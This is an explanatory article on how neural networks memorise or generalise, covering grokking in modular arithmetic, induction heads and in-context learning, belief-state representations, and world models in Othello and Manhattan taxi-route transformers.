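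To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on sums with random answers, which a network can only memorise. The more sums a network had to memorise, the larger its parameters had to be to produce the same scores. In networks that used the algorithm, the number of training sums made no difference to the size of the parameters, though results varied a lot between runs.

The theory also predicted that a network that has grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on only a few of the sums, because memorising so few takes smaller weights than computing them. Nobody had reported this effect before, but experiments confirmed it. Below a certain number of sums, accuracy on the rest fell from 100% to almost zero, and the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The network already answered every sum in the smaller set correctly, so switching methods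 could not improve its accuracy on them. Near the threshold, the theory allowed for a mixture of the two methods. In at least 6 of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 sums, the network ended up only partly accurate on new sums, including one run at 83%.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their division experiment. The networks of Nanda and colleagues, on the other hand, never grokked without weight decay or some similar restraint. More recent results are just as mixed:

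- In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which used addition modulo 31, none of five networks grokked without weight decay, and all did with moderate amounts of it.
- *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that a network with 12,000 parameters, learning addition modulo 10, grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% with a moderate amount and 0% with too much.
- A network in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) grokked without weight decay but later lost the ability again, whereas a small amount of weight decay kept it stable.

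Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also tends towards small parameters, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slow. Grokking also depends on the size of the parameters at the start of training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled that size in *Omnigrok* to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic.

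### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Other researchers have since revised the account of the algorithm's middle step, which combines the two angles into one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They fixed the attention weights in some of these networks so that attention could only average the two inputs, not multiply them, and those networks still learned the task.

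Averaging the two points also works, because the point halfway between two points on a circle lies in the direction of half the sum of their angles. In the example with p = 7, the average for 5 and 4 is (−0.56, −0.70), at an angle of 231.4°. Doubling this gives 462.9°, or 102.9° after a full turn, which is again the angle of 2. The feed-forward units can double the angle using only absolute values, which they can make by adding max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because it works inside the circle, and call the earlier one the Clock.

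The Pizza can be distinguished from the Clock because it has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, which average to the centre and so give no direction. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and whether it got a sum right depended on how far apart the two numbers were. With three circles it got 91.4%. A normal transformer got 100% with three circles, and the distance between the numbers didn't matter. For the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

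*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both as versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. On a twelve-hour clock, a number with remainder 2 after division by 3 must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. A number with remainder 0 after division by 4 must be 0, 4 or 8. Only 8 is in both lists. A prime number such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but the frequencies narrow down the answer in a similar way. In the table for p = 7, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, the second to 2, 5 and 6, and only 2 gets a positive score from both.

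A network needs few frequencies even for a large clock. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for randomly chosen frequencies of equal weight, the required number grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size, p. By their formula, when p = 113, six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the correct answer leads by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Eight are enough when p = 1,130, although a complete table would need 100 times as many entries as for p = 113. The number of frequencies they found in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of p.

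Later in 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published (*On the geometry and topology of representations*). They found that the inputs to the feed-forward units form the same filled-in disc in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network, and concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't arise naturally in practice. In all these accounts, the network still places the numbers on circles at several frequencies and gives the answer that is consistent across them. Nanda and colleagues had said they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but others have already revised part of their account twice, which is a reason for caution about similar claims for models with billions of parameters.

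None of this explains why gradient descent finds circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces them to statistics of the training data. That seems plausible, because each row of the complete addition table is the row above shifted by one place. This is the same symmetry that puts the months on a circle in word counts. If so, the algorithm also comes from statistical regularities, but it still works for the 70% of sums left out of training.

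### Networks that only store

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly relabelled each photograph in a standard collection with ten categories. Ordinary image networks learned these labels perfectly, without any change to the training settings. On new photographs they were wrong 90% of the time, the same as guessing. These networks had only memorised the labels, and gradient descent produced them as readily as it produces networks that can recognise what is in new photographs.

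This result undermined the popular explanation that networks work on new data because they can only represent fairly simple rules. Restraints such as weight decay don't fully explain this success either. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that such restraints can help, but that networks often do well on new data without them. Varma and colleagues' finding about clock arithmetic may therefore be only part of the explanation for other tasks.

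Language models store text too. Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and others have got models to output passages of their training data word for word. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues object that outputting a passage doesn't by itself prove that the model memorised it. A model might give the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ because it saw the number in training or because it can multiply, and a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any text.

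They therefore measure memorisation in bits, by comparison with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

memorised bits = surprise of the reference model − surprise of the trained model

If the reference model's total surprise at a passage is 40 bits and the trained model's is 15, the trained model has memorised 25 bits of it. If the trained model's surprise is higher than the reference model's, the result counts as 0. The difference would be small for the value of 2¹⁰⁰, provided the reference model can calculate it.

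Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns, so the models could only memorise them. The number of memorised bits rose with the amount of data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

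The figure may not apply to every kind of model and data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels. That is the most these networks stored in the experiments, not an upper limit on what they could store.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each token contains about 2.2 bits that a good model can't predict, which was roughly the loss of the largest Llama 2, the model could store 13 billion tokens. That is less than a thousandth of the corpus, even if the model used its parameters for nothing else, so it can't store all the text it was trained on. But 13 billion tokens would fill more than 100,000 ordinary books, which leaves plenty of room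 for famous passages and common phrases.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text, the models memorised less of it and relied more on patterns that also hold for new text. Double descent, in which the loss on new text rises and then falls again, occurred at about the same point. Morris and colleagues call this grokking as well, although here the cause is more data rather than longer training on the same data. The result fits the idea that memorising takes more capacity with every example, while a general rule doesn't.

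### From clock arithmetic to language models

The first section described two imaginary systems that had learned multiplication, one as a table and one as a procedure. Nanda and colleagues used gradient descent to train a real transformer only on strings of symbols, and during a single training run it went from mostly recalling memorised answers to mostly computing them. This makes it hard to maintain that such training can only produce a store of memorised answers.

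The network still does only a very limited form of addition. It has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, and a table with 12,769 entries could give all the same answers. The evidence that the network doesn't use such a table is that it was trained on fewer than a third of those entries and that its answers depend on a few frequencies.

Language models also learn under very different conditions. Before it grokked, the network had gone through the same 3,830 sums about 10,000 times, whereas most language models see each document only about once, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out. A language model also needs many skills, including spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Varma and colleagues expect these to differ widely in how fast a model learns them and how large the parameters must be. In clock arithmetic, the network learns one method quickly but needs large parameters for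 it, and learns the other slowly but needs only smaller ones. No methods fall in between, and the researchers think the sudden jump in accuracy depends on that gap. With many methods in between, a model could move gradually from stored examples to general rules, at different times for different skills.

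## Patterns that appear only in the prompt

A language model can often continue a pattern that someone has just made up, such as an invented code with a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model can't store the new pattern in its parameters, which stay fixed while it runs, and the code wasn't in its training data because it didn't exist yet. Researchers have worked out how this is possible in small networks.

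### Induction heads

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed tiny transformers that had attention heads but no feed-forward layers. A transformer with no layers can use only the current token, so it can at best approximate a bigram table, which records how often each token follows another. One layer of attention adds entries for three tokens with a gap after the first, such as "keep … in mind". Elhage and colleagues could find these entries by multiplying the parameter matrices together.

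One-layer networks of this kind are compressed look-up tables, and they make a typical error. In each head, one matrix determines how strongly "in" or "at" attends to an earlier "keep", and another determines which tokens "keep" then makes more likely. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also promotes "keep … in bay".

With two layers, a pair of heads can do something that no such table does. Take the random tokens "fog seven tax oboe fog seven". If the string is repeating, the next token is "tax". The two heads find it like this:

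1. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and adds that token's identity to the stream. The position of "tax" now carries the label "after *seven*".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "seven", and its keys from the labels. Only the key at "tax" matches.
3. The induction head copies the value from that position, which raises the score of "tax".

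| Position | Token | Label from the first layer | Matches "seven"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fog | none | no |
| 2 | seven | after *fog* | no |
| 3 | tax | after *seven* | yes |
| 4 | oboe | after *tax* | no |
| 5 | fog | after *oboe* | no |
| 6 | seven | after *fog* | no |

If the matching key scores 8 and the other five score 0, softmax gives position 3 a weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 5), or 0.998. A single layer can't do this, because the key at "tax" contains no information about "seven" without the label.

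Random tokens are a hard test because stored associations can't help predict them. If each token is drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, no predictor can average less than 15.6 bits of surprise per token the first time through. When the string repeats, a table of corpus counts does no better, but copying from the earlier pass can bring the surprise close to zero. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer network a random sequence three times in a row, and in the repeats its induction heads attended to the right tokens. They describe such a network as "much more like a computer program running an algorithm" than the look-up tables of one-layer networks.

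### A sudden change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th token of a text and the 500th, which is easier to predict because more text comes before it. The difference was less than 0.22 bits until the networks had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. In small and large networks alike, it reached about 0.58 bits by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer networks formed no induction heads and showed little of this improvement.

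In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the networks got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so the networks now predicted it again, as a copying rule would.

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the network design so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which removes the need for the first of the two heads. In-context learning then developed in one-layer networks too, and earlier than before in deeper ones. They also switched off individual heads and found that in small networks without feed-forward layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

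For large models, Olsson and colleagues showed only that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. They acknowledge that other mechanisms that combine layers could form at the same time. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) supports this caution by showing that some heads in GPT-J that matter for tasks with worked examples, such as matching countries to capitals, show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also treats these heads and induction heads as distinct but correlated mechanisms.

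Some induction heads do more than copy text literally. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that attends to the matching word in an earlier translation of the same sentence. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line combines a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines in the same category. Such heads may follow the same procedure as heads that copy literally, but match representations built by earlier layers instead of exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues could not check this because they could not analyse the inner workings of heads in a model this large.

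*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified transformer to study why the change is so sudden. In that model, only three directions in the space of all parameters account for the appearance of the induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the context length.

### Counting transitions in the prompt

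If a token always has the same successor, a network can predict the next token by copying. In a Markov chain, the successor is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current token. For *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from such chains, mostly with two or three different tokens. Every sequence came from a new chain with randomly drawn probabilities, so remembering earlier chains didn't help, and the network had to estimate the probabilities from the current sequence.

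With k different tokens, the best estimate is approximately

P(j follows i) = (times j has followed i so far + 1) / (times anything has followed i so far + k)

Suppose there are three tokens, A, B and C, and in the sequence so far A has been followed by A six times, B three times and C once. Adding 1 to each count gives estimated probabilities of 7/13, 4/13 and 2/13, or 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15, for the next token after A. Adding 1 is right here because there are only three tokens and all sets of probabilities were equally likely in advance. It worked very badly for smoothing the table for "the cat", which has 50,000 possible continuations.

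The pair of heads from the random string can do nearly all of this calculation. The first head again labels each token with its predecessor. When the current token is A, the second head now finds ten positions with the label "after A" instead of one. They get the same score, so softmax gives each a weight of 1/10. The average of the values is then 6/10 A, 3/10 B and 1/10 C, which are the frequencies in the prompt. This leaves out the added 1s, but they matter less as the sequence gets longer. Edelman and colleagues proved that two layers of attention can work this way, and the attention in their trained networks matched the construction. The loss of these networks came close to the theoretical minimum, but the loss of one-layer networks did not.

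During training, the networks first gave every token the same probability. Then they used the frequency of each token in the prompt, and after a long plateau they switched quickly to the frequency of each transition from one token to the next. Language models learn corpus counts in a similar order, but these networks calculated new counts for each sequence. The simpler method may have slowed the networks down, because when Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that single-token frequencies were useless, the networks learned to use transitions much sooner.

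This is still very basic statistics, but the parameters contain a procedure for building the table of counts from the prompt rather than the table itself.

Networks don't always learn this procedure. When the training sequences came from only a few different chains, *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) could reconstruct the chains' transition probabilities from the parameters of the feed-forward part. Such a network can use the prompt only to identify the chain, then retrieve the stored probabilities. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes four phases, which depend on the number of chains and the length of training. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the networks of Edelman and colleagues were trained on an unlimited supply of new chains. A real corpus contains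 many patterns that recur and many that occur only once, so both methods would help a language model predict the text.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

In a Markov chain, everything that matters for the next token is visible. Often it isn't. Consider a process that keeps producing a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It has three hidden states, one for each kind of digit it can produce next. Someone who joins in the middle doesn't know the state, but can keep a probability for each one. After each digit, the observer multiplies each state's probability by the chance that this state would have produced the digit, moves each result on to the state that comes next, and rescales them to add up to 1. The results are called belief states:

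| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A 0 is equally likely to follow "01" and "10". But if a 0 follows, the digit after that is certain to be 0 in one case and 1 in the other. An observer who kept only the next-digit probabilities could not tell the two cases apart.

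Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent belief states. One of their processes has three hidden states and three tokens. Each of its belief states is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one hidden state, and the points form a fractal. They fitted a linear probe from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the triangle, and the probe's outputs formed the same fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs as a control, the probe put every point near the centre, so it couldn't have produced the fractal from unrelated numbers.

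A second process generates two random digits, each 0 or 1, then a third that is 1 only if exactly one of the first two is 1. Knowing one of the three digits doesn't help predict either of the others, so the correlation between any two is zero. The process has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next token. The network still represented these states differently. The distances between its internal points closely matched those between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched those between next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). No single layer contained the whole arrangement, so the probe needed the numbers from all layers together.

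The loss scores only the next token, but it does so at every position. Training therefore favors preserving a difference that doesn't matter now but can matter a few tokens later. A network doesn't have to represent the belief states linearly, though. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with handpicked parameters that predicts the second process perfectly without doing so.

These processes had three to five hidden states, and the evidence came from probes alone. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) adds an intervention that replaces the part of the stream encoding one belief state with the part encoding another. After the replacement, the network's predictions matched those of an ideal observer who held the new belief almost as closely as the unaltered network's predictions match the correct ones for its own input.

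Interventions of this kind are complicated because they also change the next-token probabilities, which the belief state determines. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) therefore also tests steering along directions that leave those probabilities unchanged, and reports that this still has a distinctive effect on the models' later representations.

The idea is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody knows the true hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) addresses this by using a hidden variable with eight values to steer one language model as it writes, then training a second model on the resulting text. A linear probe on the second model recovers a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief. However, the probe's R² was only about 0.08 lower on a control model whose training text contained the eight states equally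 often but did not follow the rule for moving between them. Most of what the probe recovered may therefore come from recognizing the current state from recent text, rather than from learning the hidden process.

### Learning to predict language without having trained on any

Edelman and colleagues and Shai and colleagues trained their networks on the same kind of data that the networks later had to predict. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, October 2026) describes a model that was trained only on artificial sequences and then predicted Wikipedia text from the prompt. It has 300 million parameters, and its tokens are bytes, the 256 values that computers use to store text.

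The training sequences come from small random programs. Each program has 8 to 32 numbers and updates them with random equations that each combine several of the numbers. After each step, eight of the numbers determine the next byte, one bit each, and the rest stay hidden. Most of the numbers change at every step, but some change only every 2, 4 or up to 64 steps, which creates dependencies over long distances. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich call each program a language, although it has no words or meanings. They trained the model on 150 billion bytes and used a new program for every sequence, so the model could only lower its loss by learning to work out an unfamiliar program from its output.

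They then gave it Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, with the parameters fixed. Its surprise started at 8 bits per byte, the value for guessing. After a million bytes, which is about 200,000 words of English, it was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. (The languages aren't directly comparable, because a character takes one byte in English but three in Hindi or Chinese.)

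An ordinary compression program can also start with no knowledge of a language and get better at predicting a file as it goes along. PPMd, for example, keeps counts of what followed recent strings earlier in the file. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich don't report how it does on the Wikipedia texts. The model needed fewer bits per byte than PPMd for computer code (1.54 against 1.82) and recorded speech (4.18 against 4.90). For DNA it needed 1.94, only slightly fewer than the 1.99 needed when using simple counts of which byte follows which.

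The model also predicted some mathematical sequences well. In the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, term n depends on whether the binary form of n contains an odd or even number of adjacent pairs of 1s. Correlations between terms a fixed distance apart are zero at every distance, yet after a million terms the model's surprise was only 0.04 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. The model could have done this without finding the rule, by matching the last 20 terms with an earlier occurrence. That would work well because the sequence contains only 152 different stretches of 20 terms, out of about a million possible ones.

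For a sequence that marks which numbers are prime, the surprise was 0.28 bits, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that knows only how common primes are at that point. Ruling out even numbers would lower the 0.37 to about 0.30, and ruling out multiples of 3 as well would lower it to 0.25, so reaching 0.28 doesn't require much insight into primes.

The model also predicts Wikipedia text less well than ordinary language models do. On natural language, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich measured only how well it predicts bytes, so it is unclear whether it learned anything like subject-verb agreement. They chose the settings of their random programs according to how well the trained models did on natural language, so text influenced the training data even though the model never trained on text.

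Two other projects suggest the basic effect is real. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) had already trained a transformer on the output of random computations and tested it on real-world data without further training. Cowsik, Dolev and Li (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, had one model write programs and another learn to predict their output. The second model's loss on natural data, which neither model had trained on, fell predictably as the amount of computation increased.

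### Correlation-finding, one level up

A sceptic could accept all of these results and say that the networks still only find correlations, just more abstract ones. Text repeats itself, so "what followed this token before will probably follow it again" is a regularity of the corpus like any other, and gradient descent found it as it finds the others. An induction head even looks something up, though in the prompt rather than the training data.

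This is correct as a claim about the training signal, since training on the artificial sequences would not have helped unless they had something in common with Wikipedia. But it does not show that the network looks up stored correlations. Olsson and colleagues note that the rule "if B followed A earlier, predict B after A" applies whatever the two tokens are. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a store would need 2.5 billion separate entries, one for each pair, and the network would have to have met every pair in training. If the network instead retrieved a general pattern of repetition, it would still have to fill in the blanks in that pattern from the prompt, which is a calculation.

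The sceptic can also define "correlation" broadly enough to include any calculation that predicts tokens from earlier ones, even one that estimates a hidden state. Saying that models only find correlations then doesn't imply that they will fail at any task, and neither does calling them "stochastic parrots".

A narrower version of the claim, that a network can only extend patterns that appear in the prompt, can be tested. Such a network should fail when the prompt has a simple explanation but no visible pattern. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model fails this way on the binary digits of π. A short program can calculate these digits, but after a million of them the model's loss was still 1 bit per digit, the same as for coin tosses.

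## Othello boards, Manhattan streets and planetary orbits

A list of moves in a board game determines the position without containing the board, and a list of turns determines where a taxi is without containing a map. Researchers have trained transformers on such lists and looked for a representation of the board or map inside the transformers. Two groups examined the same network trained on taxi routes and came to opposite conclusions.

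### What counts as a world model

Researchers call an internal board or map a world model, but they use the term in several ways. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experiments can test. A network's internal numbers contain a world model if a simple function g turns them into a simplified description φ of the world behind the data:

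g(internal numbers) = φ(world)

For a board game, φ(world) could be the contents of every square, and g could be a linear probe. The function g has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the board from the list of moves alone, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success.

The definition concerns what is inside a network, not how accurate its predictions are. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not say that a look-up table for tic-tac-toe has a model of the game, even if the table's predictions were perfect.

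They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input, and *emergent* only if no simple function can compute it from the output. It is *causal* if changing it changes the output as expected. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at 1 made the network write positive reviews, and fixing it at 0 made it write negative ones.

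The condition about learning is harder to meet than it sounds. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the maps of places in language models may fail it, because word counts already contain similar maps. They also suspect that general-purpose models have at best *local* world models, which work for only some inputs.

### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue Othello games. Each token named only the square of the new disc, so the data did not include colours, captures or which squares are neighbours.

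Suppose Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6. Working this out requires keeping track of the change on D5, although the list of moves contains only "C5".

One version of the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Another version trained on roughly 110,000 championship games, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal.

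To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5. Black has four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. On the withheld games, only 0.02% of the copy's top predictions were illegal. A table of whole move sequences would have had no entry for any of these games. This test alone doesn't rule out a table of shorter sequences, but such a table would probably do badly because a disc's colour can depend on much earlier moves.

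Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the residual stream whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

On average, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that detected only which squares were occupied and picked their colours at random would be wrong on about a quarter of the board. The linear probes did little better than that. Whether a square is occupied follows directly from which tokens have appeared, so only the colours would count as learned. The nonlinear probe predicted the colours well from the trained networks and badly from the untrained one, so it was not computing the captures by itself.

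For the intervention, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers x until the probe read a different board:

x′ = x − step size × slope

The slope here measures how fast the probe's error for the desired board rises with each internal number. In the example, changing D5 back to white should have these effects:

| Disc on D5 | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| black, as in the real game | C4, C6, E6 |
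| white, after the change | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

No real game can reach the second position, because Black's move to C5 always captures D5. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 changes that led to reachable positions and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, counting both missing and wrong moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case for the reachable positions and 0.06 for the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 if the changes had had no effect. They had to repeat each change in several layers, because otherwise the next layer partly restored the true colour.

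This is very good evidence that the network uses its internal board to choose moves. The unreachable positions are especially strong evidence because no store of recorded games could contain them.

### A simpler code, and many narrow rules

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation by changing the probe's labels. They trained the probe to label each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

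A linear probe may fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong labels. Suppose a network represents each square with a number: +1 for a disc of the player about to move, −1 for an opponent's disc, and 0 for an empty square. A black disc that stays in place gives +1, −1, +1, −1 as the turns alternate, and a white one gives the opposite. Both average zero, so a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, can't separate black from white. A nonlinear probe can, by multiplying this number by another that records whose turn it is. If the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead, a linear probe can read the disc's owner directly from the number, and adding a multiple of one direction to the stream is enough to change the owner.

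A 2024 analysis by the pseudonymous researcher jylin04 and three others, cited in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), described the way Othello-GPT calculates the board as a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. An invented example of such a heuristic is "if the last move was A4, B4 holds an opposing disc and C4 holds one of the mover's own, change the owner of B4." A human programmer would write one capture rule and apply it to every square and direction.

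Some of this untidiness is probably unavoidable. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and starts with no information that B4 lies between A4 and C4, so it may have to learn the capture rule separately for each part of the board. With 60 squares and at most eight directions, that means only hundreds of cases, whereas there are far too many possible games to store. Narrow rules about the contents of squares can also calculate a board, but unreliably, because a rule for a rare situation can be wrong or missing. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network can use a world model and brittle heuristics together, and they consider Othello-GPT a likely example.

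Other networks also seem to learn the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and report that the models learned very similar features of the game. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues had earlier found that a transformer trained on lists of chess moves predicts legal moves with high accuracy, and Adam Karvonen reported in 2024 that a chess model represents the board internally.

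### Directions for Manhattan taxis

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model represents a map or a board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board. Two different positions can also allow the same next moves and lead to different legal moves only much later, as some belief states do.

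Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two stricter tests and applied them to taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride is a list with a starting point, a destination and one compass direction per street, such as N or SW. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some transformers on the shortest routes, some on the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks. The random-walk model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 4.7 billion tokens.

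The models did very well by ordinary standards. For new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were as short as possible.

The compression test uses two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. Any continuation that is possible after one is also possible after the other, so the model should accept the same ones. (A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%.) The distinction test uses two different situations and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are possible in only one of them. A perfect map would score 1 on everything:

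| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| nearly shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from routes that the random-walk model wrote for 6,400 random pairs of places. Their program added a non-existent street only if it couldn't fit a route onto the map otherwise. The resulting map was full of impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east. For comparison, they built another map from correct routes in which they had changed turns at random, at the same rate as the model's errors. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random mistakes.

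Detours also led to invalid routes. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model was affected much less. With three quarters of the turns replaced, 74% of its routes were still valid, or 51% if the replacement was always the legal turn it rated least likely.

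Training data made a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves. The network trained on championship games didn't match most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, and it failed as soon as forced moves began. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain far less information about the rules.

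Vafa and colleagues also applied the tests to existing language models, using puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, which gave it a compression score of 0.21.

They concluded that the taxi models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

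### A street map inside the random-walk model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate street map inside the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all positions, which gave a direction they call the intersection's feature. On new rides, the best-matching feature at layer 18 identified the taxi's position 99.7% of the time.

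To test whether the model uses these features, Beckmann and colleagues moved the taxi to a different place in the model's internal numbers:

h′ = h + 1.5 × feature of the new intersection − 1.5 × feature of the old one

Suppose the taxi is one street south of its destination, so the correct turn is N. If the change moves it to one street east of the destination, the model should predict W instead. In 200 such tests, the model predicted the correct turn for the new intersection 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when the change used the features of random intersections.

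A map also needs the streets between intersections. Beckmann and colleagues added one intersection's feature to the stream, gave the model a direction, and measured which of 4,516 features grew most at the next token. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6% of the streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. In a separate test on ordinary rides, linear probes identified the next intersection correctly in 89.2% of cases. This test used intersections left out of the probes' training.

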